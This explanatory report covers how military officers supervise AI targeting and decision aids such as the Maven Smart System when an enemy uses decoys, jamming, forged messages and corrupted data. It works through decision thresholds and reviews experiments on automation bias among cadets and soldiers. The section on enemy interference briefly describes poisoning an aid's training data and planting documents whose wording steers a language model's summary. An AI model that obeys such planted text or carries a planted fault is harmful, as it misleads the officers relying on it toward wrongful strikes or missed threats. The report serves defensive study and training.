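# Training military officers to supervise AI decision aids under attack

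## What officers supervise, and how an enemy can interfere

An AI decision aid is software that identifies, predicts, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Military writers also call it a decision-support system, or DSS. Armed forces use these aids to find targets in satellite and drone imagery, draft and compare plans, schedule supplies and warn of attacks. The officer who uses an aid supervises it and is responsible for what the unit does with its advice. In war, the officer also faces an enemy who wants to make that advice wrong or cut it off. Training therefore has to cover both the software's ordinary mistakes and those an enemy causes.

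In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the tasks of AI decision aids into three groups: awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Awareness includes keeping a live map of friendly and enemy positions, while matching a weapon to a target is part of planning and execution. They are most sceptical of prediction, because human behaviour doesn't follow physical laws and the events commanders want to predict, such as uprisings, are rare. Armies have tried it anyway, and *Raven Sentry* describes an algorithm for US intelligence analysts in Afghanistan that could predict where attacks would happen.

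A decision aid differs from software that steers a weapon, such as the guidance of a missile in its last seconds of flight. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers weapon systems but not aids that recommend targets or rank courses of action (the candidate plans a staff compares before the commander chooses one). The main safeguard with an aid is the person who reads its advice.

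### Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to fighting units. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a public explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes in detail how the system works.

AI decision aids take in a great deal of data. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the 2026 war with Iran, the inputs included radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target.

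The platform displays a map with boxes on it. When a user selects a box, the platform proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike that target. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users interact with the platform through typed conversation. They can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help an analyst work out courses of action.

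*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives examples of what such an aid can generate for staff officers in other roles. An air defender would get a list of threatening aircraft and the units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner would see which units are likely to run short of ammunition and how to resupply them.

People approve strikes, but approval can involve very different amounts of thought. Analysts review the models' labels. A strike request then goes to the chain of command, and once a human approves it, Maven sends the target data and the fire order straight to the artillery's own control system. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US side of the Iran war, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes this promise but cautions that what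 a system can do is separate from the rules for its use. According to *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, software can make every connection from sensor to weapon except target approval, which a person gives. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

AI decision aids are attractive because they let a small staff work quickly. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work evenly and no target was reviewed twice, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

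Maven has also spread well beyond targeting specialists. A Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Relying on one system is convenient day to day, but it leaves a staff with fewer alternatives when Maven fails.

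### Accept, check, override, abandon

Suppose the aid labels a vehicle at the edge of a village as a missile launcher. The officer can accept the advice and act on it. The officer can check it by looking for evidence before deciding, for example by asking a patrol that can see the road. The officer can override it, perhaps because the patrol reports a fuel truck, which means rejecting this one piece of advice but still using the aid for everything else. Or the officer can abandon the aid and work by another method, such as a paper map, radio reports and analysts who read the raw imagery.

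Checking helps only if the second source is independent of the first. Analysts once had to walk between terminals and compare printouts, which was slow, but each terminal gave a partly separate view. A fused display combines those views, and an officer who confirms a box on it by clicking through to the drone feed it came from learns little. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that people may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

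Abandoning an aid takes preparation. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders keep any deployment reversible, and adjust or end it when conditions change in ways that affect performance. But a cell of 20 that abandons its aid can't immediately take up the manual method of a cell of 2,000. It can do less, more slowly, and only if somebody has practised. An officer also needs different grounds for overriding an aid and for abandoning it. One contradicted label is enough to justify an override, but abandoning the aid requires some reason to think that the fault affects other labels too, or that nobody can tell which ones it affects.

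### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an intelligence officer might keep a "tank" on the target list after a scout has reported that it is a tractor. The bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a battery fires on a plywood launcher because the aid labelled it real. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a watch officer ignores a dust cloud on the horizon because the aid hasn't drawn a box around it.

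Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting an aid's advice when following it would give better results. For example, a commander might dismiss an accurate ambush warning because last week's alarm was false. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the aid's accuracy in the current conditions. An officer with calibrated trust accepts vehicle detections on a clear day but asks for a second source in fog.

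Correcting either automation bias or aversion need not cause the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the two as distinct, so a person free of automation bias may simply be using the aid well. They also cite a finding that, across earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This matters for anyone facing an enemy because good performance makes people less watchful.

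Experience doesn't reliably restore watchfulness. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace reliance to the user, the system's design and the organisation's rules and habits, with stress, workload and lack of time also contributing. A course can directly change how officers use the system, but it can do little about a confusing display or a headquarters that rewards only speed.

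### How an enemy interferes

Spoofing means feeding a sensor, network or AI system false signals or data so that it reports something untrue, for example by using decoys, corrupted data or forged messages. Denial means making the aid unavailable, for example by jamming or destruction.

An enemy can use decoys and altered signatures to change the scene that a sensor records. A signature is a pattern that reveals what something is, such as its shape, heat, radio emissions or routine. A crew can imitate a launcher's signature by putting a heater inside an inflatable one, or hide a real launcher's signature by covering it with netting and keeping its radio silent. Changes in routine can also mislead. Michigan Public (2026) reported that before the Iran war, Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual spots at headquarters, and US warplanes parked in southern Israel as a distraction while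 Israel readied its own jets at a base in the north. Software that counted aircraft in satellite pictures of the south would have counted correctly. The error would have been in inferring from that count where the attack would start, so inspecting the sensor would not have revealed it.

Corrupted data can enter an aid while its developers train it or while a staff uses it. During training, an enemy who plants altered or mislabelled examples can create a fault that stays hidden until it matters. During use, the easiest route is through open sources, because some aids take in social media posts and other material from the internet. AI tools make it very easy to take a real satellite image from a public map service and add fake damage to it, as the German broadcaster DW reported during the Iran war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried a researcher's account of a rise in such images on social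 media. The people who made them wanted to influence public opinion, but the same method would work against any aid that collects open-source pictures. Many commercial satellite firms had meanwhile limited public access to high-resolution imagery, which left fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

Forged messages imitate people or systems that a staff trusts. A false position report puts a friendly unit in the wrong place on the map, and a false order can make a unit move. An aid may also take in chat traffic, intelligence reports and uploaded documents, so an officer can see the same forgery twice, first as a message and then in the aid's summary, and mistake it for two sources. If a language model writes the summary, an enemy can also plant a document containing wording that steers the model's answer.

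Jamming overwhelms a radio or satellite link with noise, and a missile can cut the link permanently. The Space Review published imagery of the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain showing wrecked satellite terminals that had carried high-capacity, near-real-time communications. Computers are as exposed as links. Pentagon officials want secure computing in the main theatres and in containers near the front, according to Harper, which would reduce dependence on distant data centres but put more machines within the enemy's reach. Partial loss can be worse for the supervisor than total loss because it is less obvious. A district whose feeds have frozen may look on the map like one where nothing is happening.

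### Why past accuracy stops being a guide

An accuracy figure is an average over the conditions of a test. If an aid mislabels five objects in a hundred, and the errors occur roughly at random, an officer can plan for them. But an enemy who understands the aid can make the errors occur where they do the most harm.

Suppose an aid marks 100 objects as launchers, and 95 of them are real. The enemy then sets out 100 decoys, good enough that the aid marks every one. The screen now shows 200 launchers, of which 105 are false, so the share of correct marks has fallen from 95% to less than half. The software hasn't changed, and the aid's confidence scores may not drop, because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, image classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong labels.

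Agreement between sensors also becomes weaker evidence when an enemy uses decoys. If two sensors each err one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, they will err together about one time in a hundred. But a decoy with the right shape and heat fools the camera and the infrared sensor at once, so the second sensor adds almost no information.

Ordinary changes in conditions cause a milder version of the problem. Probasco recounts that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. The soldiers could see the weather, but an enemy hides the signs of its interference and tries something else after the fix. Armies also hide their most valuable equipment in peacetime, so developers may have the least data for training and testing an aid on the objects that matter most. The results of a strike can mislead too.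 If the staff judges the damage through the same cameras that the decoy fooled, it may record the decoy as a destroyed launcher, which makes the aid look more accurate.

An enemy can also benefit when officers distrust all of an aid's advice. A few crude forgeries, meant to be found, might persuade a staff to abandon an aid that is still right about nearly everything, and this would take the enemy less effort than jamming it. Officers have to ask who could have caused the aid to give a particular piece of advice and how hard that would have been, which they can't learn from its accuracy in last year's tests.

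Several kinds of evidence bear on whether officers can learn to supervise AI decision aids under attack. Theory can show when checking is worth the time, but not whether tired people will check. Experiments on soldiers and cadets measure how people treat advice, usually at a screen and without a live opponent. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of cadets, call the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited. Experiments that compare trained with untrained people come closest to showing that the teaching itself made a difference. Curricula and doctrine record what schools intend to teach. Wargames and field exercises include an adversary but usually lack a comparison group. Accidents show how people behave when the stakes are real, but these cases drew attention because something had gone wrong.

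## Theory: when advice should be accepted, checked or set aside

An officer who sees the label "hostile" on a screen can make two mistakes: striking something harmless, or leaving a real threat alone. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a rule for weighing them. Let p be the probability that the label is right, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful strike and C_miss the cost of a missed threat. A strike does harm only if the label is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire does harm only if the label is right, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The officer should therefore act on the label only if

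p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a wrongful strike and a missed threat would be equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50%. If a wrongful strike would be nine times as bad as a missed threat, as it might be when the track could be an airliner, the threshold is 90%. For a ship that may have a missile closing on it, a miss might be four times as bad as a wasted shot, which puts the threshold at 20%. An aid can at best estimate p, the probability that the track is a threat. How bad each error would be depends on the mission and on the commander's judgement, and the rules of engagement may forbid a strike even when p is above the threshold, so two officers with identical screens can be right to act differently.

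### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an air-defence staff is watching 1,000 tracks, the moving objects on its display, and 100 of them are hostile. The aid labels 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones as hostile. That gives 95 correct labels and 45 false ones, so a "hostile" label is right 68% of the time. The figure is well below 95% because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false labels. If wrongly accepting the label and wrongly rejecting it would be equally harmful, the threshold for accepting it is 50%, and the officer can accept it.

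Now the enemy launches decoys, and the share of harmless tracks that the aid flags rises from 5% to 30%. The aid still finds the same 95 hostile tracks, but it also flags 270 harmless ones, so its label is right only 26% of the time. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the officer should no longer act on the label alone. The ship's captain, with a threshold of 20%, should still fire, but nearly three in four shots will be at harmless objects, and the enemy may have launched the decoys to use up the ship's ammunition.

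Officers seldom know whether a deception is under way. Suppose an officer, before looking at any label, estimates the probability of deception as d. The expected false-flag rate is then 5% plus 25% times d, and a label is right half the time when d is about 22%. If d is higher, an officer who considers false alarms and misses equally bad should stop acting on the label alone.

Each "hostile" label is itself some evidence of deception, because the staff sees 365 such labels with decoys and 140 without. An officer who starts at the 22% threshold, which may seem low, should put the chance of deception at about 43% after seeing one. A sudden rise in the number of labels is a warning for the same reason.

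An enemy can also hide, so that the aid flags fewer tracks. In the original example, only five of the 860 unflagged tracks are hostile, or 0.6%. If camouflage cut the aid's detection rate from 95% to 50%, 50 of 905 unflagged tracks would be hostile, or 5.5%. Suppose missing a threat is 20 times as bad as sending a patrol that would find it. The patrol is then worth sending at 5.5% but not at 0.6%. Unflagged tracks have no label to alert the officer to this risk, so the officer has to ask how likely it is that the enemy is hiding something.

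### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the staff can check each flagged track with a second sensor, which reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile tracks and 10% of harmless ones. With decoys in the air, the sensor confirms 76 of the aid's 95 correct "hostile" labels and 27 of its 270 false ones. When the aid and the sensor both report "hostile", the track is hostile 74% of the time, compared with 26% for the aid alone, so an officer who considers a false alarm and a missed threat equally harmful can act.

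| Evidence | Chance the track is hostile, no decoys | Chance the track is hostile, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's label alone | 68% | 26% |
| An independent sensor also reports "hostile" | 94% | 74% |
| An independent sensor reports "harmless" | 32% | 7% |
| A second sensor repeats the same spoofed data | – | 26% |

These gains depend on the second sensor's independence from the aid. If it receives the same spoofed data, it confirms every label, true or false, and the probability stays at 26%. Partial independence gives a smaller gain. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed 40% of the false labels instead of 10%, agreement would raise the probability only to 41%, and the officer should still hold fire. The relevant error rate is the second sensor's rate on objects the aid has already mislabelled, which can't be inferred from its general accuracy.

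Checking takes time, and it helps only when the result could change the decision. With this sensor, and if the two kinds of error are equally serious, the result can change the decision when p is between about 11% and 82%. Below that range, p stays under 50% even after a confirmation, and above it, p stays over 50% even after a contradiction. A check helps most near the threshold. At 50%, it reduces the expected number of wrong decisions from 50 in 100 to 15, while at 68% it reduces them from 32 to 17. The officer has to weigh that reduction against the harm that delay could cause.

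The example also shows that an officer can have reason to override a label without having reason to abandon the aid. With decoys in the air, 26% of flagged tracks are hostile, compared with 10% of all tracks. The labels are too weak to justify a strike, but the staff can still use them to decide where to point the second sensor. The officer has grounds to abandon the aid once it flags harmless tracks at the same rate as hostile ones, because its labels then carry no information about which tracks are hostile.

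### Why people depart from the rule

An aid can make people's decisions worse, although in theory it can't do so for a perfect decision-maker, who would ignore useless advice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that put the threshold at about 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. In the worked example, the decoys reduce the share of all tracks the aid classifies correctly from 95% to 72.5%, which is within that range.

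People also underuse good advice. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but recent studies at the time had found that people with an aid fell well short of using it as well as possible.

One cause is complacency, which in this research means monitoring an aid less often than the risk warrants, with failures as a result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often, but still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

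Another cause is the loss of situational awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. As automation takes over more of a task, people keep track of less of this. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. With more automation, people had a lighter workload and performed better in routine conditions, but they had poorer situational awareness and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. An officer may therefore find it harder to abandon an aid that goes straight from detection to a ranked list of strikes than one that only marks vehicles on a map.

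Heavy workload may also stop people from learning how good the aid currently is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports an experiment in which the participants' only task was to classify vessels. The paper suggests that busier operators might stop tracking the aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it, but the experiment didn't test this. If the suggestion is right, an officer who trusted the aid in the morning could trust it just as much in the afternoon, even though the enemy has since launched decoys.

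Giving an officer only one task may not prevent automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found the bias in people who had a single task as well as in those who had several. The single task was usually a diagnosis that was hard to verify, as is deciding whether a formation is preparing to attack. Most specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had believed that the bias occurred only when people juggled several tasks.

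An aid's perceived authority can also lead people to accept its advice. People often believe that a machine analyses better than they can, and they hand over responsibility along with the task, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for health-care managers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that doctors reportedly defer most to machine advice that a case is normal. The military equivalent would be a screen showing no threats. An aid that headquarters bought and the commander uses also has some of their authority, and a junior officer may find it as hard to contradict as a superior.

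Fear of blame can shift the threshold. An officer who wrongly overrides the aid has to explain a personal decision, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the aid. Suppose the two mistakes are equally harmful, but the officer expects only a quarter of the usual blame for a wrongful strike that the aid recommended. The officer's private threshold then falls from 50% to 20%, so a label that is right 26% of the time seems good enough to act on. The officer may already understand the aid, in which case more technical instruction wouldn't help.

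In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) finds a dilemma in the rules on accountability. Holding commanders responsible for what they should have known may discourage them from using systems they can't fully understand. Holding them responsible only for what they could have known may let a machine's opacity hide human failure.

People sometimes depart from the rule by following AI advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with AI predictions to help them. When the AI was confident, people would have scored higher by following it. They gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but put too much on their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore investigate too little and trust a first impression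 too much. Telling officers to be more sceptical of AI addresses neither problem.

### Steadily accurate aids

Lyell and Coiera's review, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, reports that steadily accurate aids produce more automation-bias errors than aids whose accuracy varies. An obvious lesson for training would be to have officers practise with an unreliable aid.

The size of the automation bias effect is uncertain because, as Lyell and Coiera warn, studies report the bias in very different ways and few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group. An aid can also be steady without being accurate. If it is wrong four times in ten, day after day, its performance is steady, but its users see errors often enough to be reminded to check it.

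A count of automation-bias errors can mislead. A staff that accepts everything from an aid that is right 99 times in 100 makes one error per 100 decisions, and that error counts as automation bias. Another staff has an aid whose accuracy varies and averages 80 in 100. Its officers are more alert and catch half of the aid's mistakes, but they still make ten errors per 100 decisions. Armies therefore shouldn't make aids less accurate to keep officers alert.

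Officers who practice with a good aid learn little about its failures. If an aid errs at random once in 100 times, an officer who sees 50 pieces of its advice in an exercise has a 60% chance of seeing no error. That officer then has reason to believe the aid is always right. Adding random errors to the exercise would correct that belief, but it would teach only the average error rate, which an enemy can change quickly.

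The exercise should tie the aid's accuracy to conditions that the officer can notice. Accuracy might fall when the number of labels suddenly rises, when two feeds that usually differ a little become identical, or when an enemy unit known to use decoys moves into the area. If the training has worked, trained officers should check the aid's advice more often than untrained ones when these signs are present, and about as often when they are absent. If they check more often in both cases, the training has only made them more suspicious in general.

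General suspicion of an aid can also lead people to reject useful help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* explains that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to mistakes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes past trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. The experiments on training can test whether showing trainees an aid's failures improves their judgement or only lowers their trust.

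### When confidence misleads

Sometimes the officer should let the machine act. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from a carrier, pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and is responsible for it. Kahn argues that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

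Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for judgements about information. In their experiment, which used GPT-4o from 2024, the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. They estimated that with a leading model of mid-2026, people would still decide some cases, but the results would be only negligibly better than with the AI alone.

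Both examples depend on conditions that an enemy can upset. A catapult launch follows physics that engineers have tested many times, and no adversary designs the next launch. Agarwal and colleagues' arrangement requires a calibrated AI, one that is right nine times in ten when it gives a probability of 90%. In war, an enemy would want the aid to give its highest probabilities when it is wrong. If aids keep improving, an officer may add little to them in ordinary conditions, and the case for human review will rest mainly on the conditions in which calibration fails.

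An AI decision aid's confidence can far exceed its accuracy even without an enemy attack, as a US Air Force test from 2021 showed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers had trained an experimental target-recognition program to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the ground from a slant. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down and was searching for several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

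Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the figure came from a test with a changed sensor and viewing angle. It provides little evidence about the targeting software of 2026. The kind of failure still matters, because an officer can't detect it from the confidence score. If the 25% applied to each label the program produced, an officer who believed the 90% would make the wrong choice whenever the probability needed to justify a strike lay between the two figures. That range covers every case from a wrongful strike being a third as bad as a missed threat to it being nine times as bad.

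A checking rule based only on confidence would also have failed here. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the check uses the second sensor from the worked example, 90% confidence in a label is too high for a check to change the decision, so the officer would skip the check. At the true figure of 25%, the check would have been well worth making. The useful warning was the change of sensor and angle, which the staff could have known about without understanding the software.

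### Pfaff's case for cognitive fit

The threshold rule works best for questions whose answers somebody can eventually verify, such as whether a vehicle was a launcher. An aid that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan is harder to judge. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argued that for such advice armies should mainly ask whether the people, software and procedures together have "cognitive fit", rather than whether the AI is reliable. Cognitive fit means that they suit the situation well enough to help commanders understand it and adapt.

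Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data usually brings people closer to it. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, and Pfaff accepts past accuracy as a reasonable basis for trust there because people can verify the answers and retrain the software. An enemy's intention is a mystery, because nobody can look up the correct answer beforehand and the outcome may not settle it afterwards. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Without a record of right and wrong answers, there is no accuracy figure to put into the threshold rule.

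Pfaff also argues that reliability leads to complacency, citing the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who hold that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

Pfaff proposes that staffs score three kinds of fit in every decision cycle and watch for a decline. Representational fit is how well the system detects and presents what matters, including its own uncertainty. Inferential fit is how plausible and coherent its explanations are. Adaptive fit is how well people and software revise their view after acting. Pfaff suggests, for example, that officers list competing explanations of the enemy's behaviour and score how well each accounts for the evidence.

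This describes staff work better than a single accuracy figure does, and officers can use it when nobody can calculate p. But a skilled deceiver can make a wrong prediction fit. Pfaff wants systems to achieve "cognitive resonance", which is the degree to which their recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Suppose a commander expects an attack from the north, and an enemy planning to attack from the south parks vehicles in the north and generates radio traffic there. The aid predicts a northern attack. The prediction accounts for the evidence, agrees with what the staff knows of enemy doctrine and matches the commander's expectations, so it scores well, and its score may keep rising until the real attack begins.

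Feedback may come too late to help. Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully judge fit before acting, but argues that a system needs only to fit better than competing systems. In a deception, though, the competitor controls part of the environment the system must fit. The proposed measures also depend on reliability. One scores the aid's detection of anomalies by how many of its alarms are genuine and how many real anomalies it misses. Another compares a hypothesis with the commander's threshold for action. Fit therefore works better as an addition to reliability than as a replacement, and the monograph describes its framework as a complement to existing approaches.

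Pfaff's method could answer much of this objection if staffs always included deception among the competing explanations and asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the enemy were staging it. Radio traffic is easy to fake and would appear in a feint as readily as in a real attack, so it should not change the odds. Loaded fuel convoys are hard to divert. If they were five times as likely before a real attack as before a feint, seeing them would raise an officer's estimate of the probability of a real attack from 50% to 83%. The officer would be judging evidence about intentions by how easily the enemy could have produced it, as was done with the second sensor's report.

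## Experiments on how soldiers and cadets use AI advice

Only a few experiments have tested how soldiers or cadets use AI advice, and their results differ. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from a person. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions with or without AI labels on the screen.

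### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (journal version 2024), designed the test that West Point cadets later took. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the taper of the wings and the shape of the tail.

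Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, and something covered part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds it completely covered one of the identifying features. After the participant gave a first answer, a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, offered an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The researchers described the team member either as extensively tested under these conditions or as still in testing, and they decided at random whether its advice was right. Participants got no advice in about one round in nine.

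Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on quiz questions, experience with programming and AI tools, and exposure to the subject. According to their model, people with the lowest score switch after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rises to 25% as scores increase, then falls to 16% at the highest score. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more, and only further education would reduce that reliance.

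The curve shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance, not bias. Somebody who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. According to an appendix to the study, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that AI background helps people tell good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they switch.

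The curve's estimates for high scorers are also based on very few people. The average score was 0.23, three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19%, roughly the same as for beginners.

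Many participants were also close to guessing. On average, they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, or 53%, in a task with only two possible answers. Following a well-tested aid is sensible for someone who is guessing, and the participants seem to have partly understood this. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, so they relied on the AI more when they were less able to check it.

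### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

The paper gives two sets of rates for following wrong AI advice. The first is 3.9% of trials for cadets (20 of 516) and 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592). The second, from a statistical model, is 8.3% and 18.2%. The two sets differ mostly because they are shares of different sets of trials. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect if they included every easy trial with AI advice, right or wrong. (For the cadets, 236 people times five rounds times the four-ninths that included AI advice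 is 524.) The advice was right in about half of these trials. Leaving those out gives about 7.8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, close to the modelled rates, which also adjust for age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI.

The modelled rates are therefore the better measure of how often people follow wrong advice. The rate was about one in 12 for cadets and more than one in six for civilians. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because they made so few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

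The same problem affects the results on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice, and that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But the 44.4% is 229 of the same 516 trials. If the AI was right in about 258 of them, cadets would have rejected correct advice 89% of the time, which is hard to believe when they could check the answer. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. If so, the experiment does not show which group was more averse to the AI, or whether aversion was more common than automation bias.

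The paper also reports inconsistent overall switching rates. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

### What could explain the cadets' advantage

Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%. When a person and an aid disagree on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. A civilian who is right 52% of the time should therefore follow almost any aid that is better than chance, but a cadet who is right 77% of the time should follow only an aid that is right more often than that. The cadets could therefore have resisted wrong advice because they were good at identifying aircraft, even if they understood AI no better than the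 civilians did.

Kahn and colleagues' model adjusts for practice accuracy, and the gap between the groups remains, which is evidence against this explanation. But the adjustment is rough because five practice rounds measure skill poorly. A cadet whose true accuracy was 77% would score three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The cadets may also have tried harder. They were the 45% who volunteered, for a tiny amount of course credit, after their course director emailed them. The civilians scored 52% in practice rounds that had clear pictures and no time limit, which suggests that many of them had not understood the task or were not paying attention.

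The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The paper argues that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but three years of using chatbots could change how they respond to the AI advice that follows. The civilians came from nine countries, including China and Russia, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

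People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the academy's teaching about AI from those of its student selection or military training. After controlling for group, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the main cause. The headline of Defense One's article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz was more careful in the article, saying that the study suggests such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

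The study shows that future officers don't inevitably accept what an AI tells them, and that people can like AI without deferring to it. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, but they were less impressed by its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

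### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to a real military decision. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision aid that a military had used for targeting, then ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project's plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says that the main comparison is between participants' assessments of intelligence about a target when it comes from an AI and when it comes from human analysts.

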